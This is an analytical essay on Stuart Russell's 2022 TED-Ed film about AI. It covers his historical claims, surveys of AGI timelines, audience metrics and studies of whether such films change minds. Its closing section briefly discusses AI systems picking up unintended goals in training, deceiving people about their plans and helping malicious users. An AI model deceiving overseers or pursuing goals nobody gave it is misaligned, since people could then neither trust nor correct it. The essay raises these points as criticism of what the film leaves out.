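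Russell's figure of a trillion person-years of learning is about right. Demographers at the Population Reference Bureau estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. Ten years of learning each would make 1.17 trillion person-years. Many of those people died as small children, but if half lived to learn for twenty years, the total is the same. His "tens of thousands of generations" is too many for *Homo sapiens*, which is about 300,000 years old. At 25 to 30 years a generation, that gives 10,000 to 12,000 generations. His number works if the count includes earlier toolmakers such as *Homo erectus*. More than half of all births have come in the last 2,000 years, so about 80 generations account for most of the trillion person-years.

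Nobody can yet test the effects of AI on learning over generations, but in the short run they seem to depend on how much of the thinking it leaves to the student. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who used an ordinary chatbot to practise mathematics did 48% better during practice than students without one, but 17% worse in an exam that everyone took without AI. A version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers largely removed the harm.

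A carefully designed AI tutor can also help students learn. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested one on 194 physics students at Harvard, who learned more than twice as much from it as from a class on the same material. The experiment covered only two lessons, so it gives little evidence of what students would remember a year later.

The best-known evidence on whether AI erodes skills people already have comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.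 The drop is worrying because these doctors were experienced. But the study was observational, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. Over three months, a temporary lapse of attention would also look the same as a lost skill.

The losses appear where people could leave the noticing or thinking to the machine, which fits Russell's account of incentives. The Harvard result suggests that the same technology can also strengthen teaching. None of this shows that the chain of teaching and learning between generations has broken. Russell thinks a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, because people do not want to become feeble. Many of today's software companies have the opposite incentive, since they earn more when customers use their products more.

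### When general-purpose AI might arrive

Russell names no survey for his median of 2045, and none of the best-known ones gives that year. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found a median of 2040. Grace and colleagues (2018), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used a stricter definition and found 2061, and their repeat of the survey in 2022 gave nearly the same answer. Russell may have been giving a rough middle of such results, though his date was somewhat earlier than those from the larger surveys. A year after the film, Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a median of 2047, close to his.

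| Year asked | Who answered | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 AI researchers | Machines do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 machine-learning researchers | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The same | 2047 |

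These dates are less certain than they seem. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate for when machines could do every task was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two estimates can hardly both be right. The film's date of 2045 is close to the estimate for tasks, but that is only weak evidence that the date is right.

AI can do much more in late 2026 than it could when the film came out in 2022. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

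Russell defines general-purpose AI as AI that can do, or quickly learn to do, any intellectual task at least as well as people. By that definition, it has not arrived. Machines have gradually become able to do more tasks since the film, which fits his point that general-purpose AI will not arrive on a single day.

Russell's own estimate in *Human Compatible* was much later than 2045. He wrote "say eighty years", which from 2019 means about the end of the century. Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible* quotes this passage along with his warning that superintelligent AI could arrive quite suddenly if only one conceptual breakthrough were missing. His caution came partly from watching earlier forecasts fail. He told the Forum that a self-driving car first drove on a freeway in 1987, and that the problem then took decades because the machines could not see well enough.

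His later public warnings have been more about the size of the change than about when it will happen. The Free Press Journal's *Massive Job Cut Claim* reports him saying that AI could cut 80% of jobs, and that boards might force chief executives to hand their decisions to AI or lose their jobs. He called for new economic and educational models and acknowledged that such transitions take decades, but if the surveys are right, general-purpose AI is only about two decades away.

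## Audience and use as an introduction to alignment

The film had about 1.9 million plays by October 2024, according to Clip Africa, a site that offers YouTube videos for download. The total is probably higher now.

This is a normal audience for TED-Ed. On its tenth birthday in March 2022, TED-Ed (2022) reported 3 billion views of 1,400 videos, or about 2.1 million each. Old hits such as a 2014 lesson on the Infinite Hotel Paradox, with more than 20 million views, raise that average. The Russell film came close to it in less than two years, so it probably did better than most. It also has slightly more views than the 1.57 million that VBQ Speakers' *The most popular TED Talks on Artificial Intelligence* gives for Russell's 2017 TED talk, though the two counts may cover different platforms.

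### From YouTube to the classroom

Mokytojo TV, a Lithuanian site for teachers, posted the film on 7 December 2022, the day after its release. Open Culture also featured it in an article that opens with predictions by the blogger Samuel Hammond. Hammond expected AI to give ordinary people more capabilities than a CIA agent has today, including the means to eavesdrop on neighbours or take on someone else's face and voice. The article then presents the film as advice on managing such a world. This is an odd fit, because Hammond was worried about people misusing AI, which Russell doesn't discuss in the film.

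TED Tech released the soundtrack as a podcast episode on 10 March 2023. That December, Educators Technology's *TED Talks on AI* (2023) listed the film second among talks for teachers, after one by Sal Khan about AI tutors, and called it "a balanced view". TED's topic page *Artificial intelligence* still included it in November 2025.

Some teachers use the animation to teach general AI literacy. A student course at the University of Baltimore, *Learning Materials* (2024), assigns it in a unit called "Humans Prevail Where AI Fails", alongside a social media post about AI speeding up human work. Students are asked to reflect on the balance between AI's potential and its pitfalls, but they could do so without noticing the alignment problem.

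Ready-made quizzes deal with Russell's argument more directly. One on the quiz platform Wayground, labelled for kindergarten through university, has a question about a major challenge in setting objectives for AI systems. The answer that matches the film is that they "require a fixed and complete objective". This presents Russell's description of AI in early 2022 as a lasting fact. A teacher's quiz for high-school English classes, also on Wayground, handles this better because it attributes the problem to Russell with the phrase "according to". Neither quiz seems to have been used much, since Wayground records only "3+" uses of the first and "2+" of the second.

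### How much attention the film received

A view count treats someone who leaves after a minute the same as someone who watches to the end. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a different measure for comparing videos about AI risk. They start from the viewer-minute, which is one minute of a video watched by one person, and adjust it for quality:

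quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × *Q*<sub>a</sub> × *Q*<sub>f</sub> × *Q*<sub>m</sub>

The three weights work as follows:

- *Q*<sub>a</sub> is the quality of the audience. It equals 1 for people picked at random from the whole world and rises if viewers have more influence or are choosing a career.
- *Q*<sub>f</sub> is how well the video gets an important message across, compared with an average minute by Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about ten years.
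- *Q*<sub>m</sub> runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the one the evaluator most wants people to hear.

These weights are largely a matter of opinion, and Abramovitch and Chen invite readers to substitute their own. The raw viewer-minutes are easier to estimate. If viewers watched 33% of the film on average, the total by October 2024 was 1.9 million views × 5.93 minutes × 0.33, or about 3.7 million viewer-minutes (roughly 62,000 hours).

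The 33% is an assumption that Abramovitch based on conversations with people who make such videos. Many of those videos are much longer, so the figure may be too low here. TED-Ed's birthday figures included 166 million hours of viewing, or an average of 3.3 minutes per view across the channel. At that rate, the film's total would be about 6.3 million viewer-minutes.

Two later films are useful comparisons for scale. *Writing Doom* (2024) is a short drama about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd. *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* (2025), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, dramatises AI 2027, a forecast in which AI development quickly gets out of control.

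| Film | Views | Length | Minutes watched per view | Viewer-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How will AI change the world?* | 1.9 million | 6 minutes | 2.0 to 3.3, assumed | 3.7 to 6.3 million |
| *Writing Doom* | 507,000 | 27 minutes | 9, assumed | 4.6 million |
| *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | 8.9 million | about half an hour | 9.4, from the channel's data | 84 million |

The 80,000 Hours figures are from late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, the film had passed 10 million views by March 2026. It had less than five times as many views as the TED-Ed film but at least 13 times as much viewing time. *Writing Doom* had about a quarter of the TED-Ed film's views but a similar amount of viewing time.

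People disagree about how much those extra minutes are worth. When the proposal appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, one commenter argued that the first minutes matter most, and would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. Abramovitch replied that the value of each extra minute falls only slightly, and asked when anyone had last acted on a video lasting less than a minute. The commenter is probably right about newcomers, because someone who has never heard of the alignment problem gains more from a first explanation than an enthusiast gains from a fiftieth. That favours a short film from a general educational channel.

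Another commenter compared viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the cases of malaria it prevents. People can watch a film for an hour and do nothing differently afterwards. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI, preferred to look at what viewers did. He pointed to a campaign group's video with the small channel Siliconversations, which urged people to write to their political representatives. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, more than the group's collaboration with a much larger channel.

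By that standard the TED-Ed film would score close to zero, since it contains no call to action on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) credits films such as *The Day After*, about nuclear war, and *Blackfish*, about captive orcas, with mobilising the public. A campaign video could fairly be judged that way, but the TED-Ed film is a lesson, so it matters more whether viewers understood the idea it explains.

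The 80,000 Hours team has struggled with the same problem. It roughly guesses that an hour watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour reading its website. By that estimate, the TED-Ed film's 62,000 hours would be worth about 200 to 20,000 hours of reading, a range too wide to be of much use to a funder.

### Do films like this change minds?

Nobody seems to have tested this film's effect on viewers. The closest study is by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks. In April 2023 it surveyed 350 Americans before and after they saw one of seven news items, 50 people per item. One item was a CNN interview in which Russell explained why AI experiments should pause.

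The group asked people to rank three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. It counted them as more aware if they moved AI up the list or added it. After the Russell interview, 48% did so. Average concern about AI rose by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, tied with an item from *The Economist* for the largest increase in the study. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 9 percentage points. The median moved much less, which suggests that a few people changed their estimates a lot.

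The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes an earlier round. Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults, again with 50 for each item, and found that awareness rose in 40% of them on average. Videos had more effect than articles. The surveys did not measure how long the effect lasted, but the group's founder, commenting on the viewer-minute proposal, put its average lasting conversion rate at 22%.

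These results make it plausible that the TED-Ed film raised some people's concern, but they probably overstate how much. There was no comparison group, and people who answer the same question just before and just after a video about AI can guess what the researchers hope to hear. The CNN interview was also a call for urgent action, whereas half of the TED-Ed film is about work and dependence. More importantly, the surveys measured worry rather than understanding. A viewer could become more worried about AI without being able to explain why a machine with a fixed objective might use up the oxygen.

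Viewers who know little about the subject may be the easiest to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. People more familiar with the subject changed their views less. But an audience with a median estimate of 50% beforehand is hardly typical of the public, and attending an evening event is a much bigger commitment than watching a six-minute film.

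Experts are harder to persuade. Field (2025) randomly assigned 111 AI researchers and engineers to read one of four texts, including a passage by Russell on alignment and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. They received Russell's passage most favorably, but the experiment found no significant shift in their views, though with so few people in each group it could easily have missed a small one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also reports that a third of these experts had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name, so even professionals might find a short introduction useful.

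### Strengths and omissions

The film works well as a first explanation. The coffee and drainpipe examples are easy to follow, and Russell explains the argument without technical terms. His standing as a textbook author probably helps too. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, which summarises an Oxford master's dissertation based on a study of 1,200 Americans, found that a credible message was a key factor in making people see AI as a risk.

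Unlike many warnings about AI, the film also offers a remedy. In the Oxford study, telling people that regulation could work seemed to win more support for it than frightening them did, which gives some reason to think that offering a remedy matters. Russell's remedy is a job for engineers, though, so most viewers cannot carry it out themselves.

The animation also explains more than some of its more popular successors. Russell gets to his central message within a minute. The 80,000 Hours team made two films built around stories, felt that it had been "circling around the central message", and then made a third to go through the whole argument.

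The film's most important omission is that a system can pick up goals in training that nobody gave it. A viewer who applies the film's account to a chatbot will look for a badly worded instruction, when the problem may be what the training rewarded. The film also leaves out deception. Its ocean machine does its damage openly, and the improved version asks permission honestly, but asking would not protect anyone if the machine misled people about its plan.

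Everyone in the film also means well. Making a machine defer to its user doesn't protect against a malicious user. If someone wanted to poison the fish, the machine could help by checking exactly which fish to poison. Open Culture's readers had just been told about the danger of malicious users.

The film also doesn't explain whose preferences a machine should follow when people disagree. Russell's coffee example involves one customer and one helper, who can settle the price between them, but the oceans belong to nobody in particular. If the machine asks whether it may go ahead, a fishing town and a shipping company could give different answers. The film refers only to "things that we mutually care about", which avoids the hard cases. Russell discusses them in *Human Compatible*, but the script leaves them out.

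The film also omits governance. It presents safer machines as something "we" could build, but doesn't cover why a company would build them if less cautious ones sold better, or who could make it do so. The editors had cut Russell's remarks on regulation.

A six-minute film can't cover all of this, but TED-Ed could at least have told people where to learn more. Viewers never hear the word "alignment", so they don't know what to search for.
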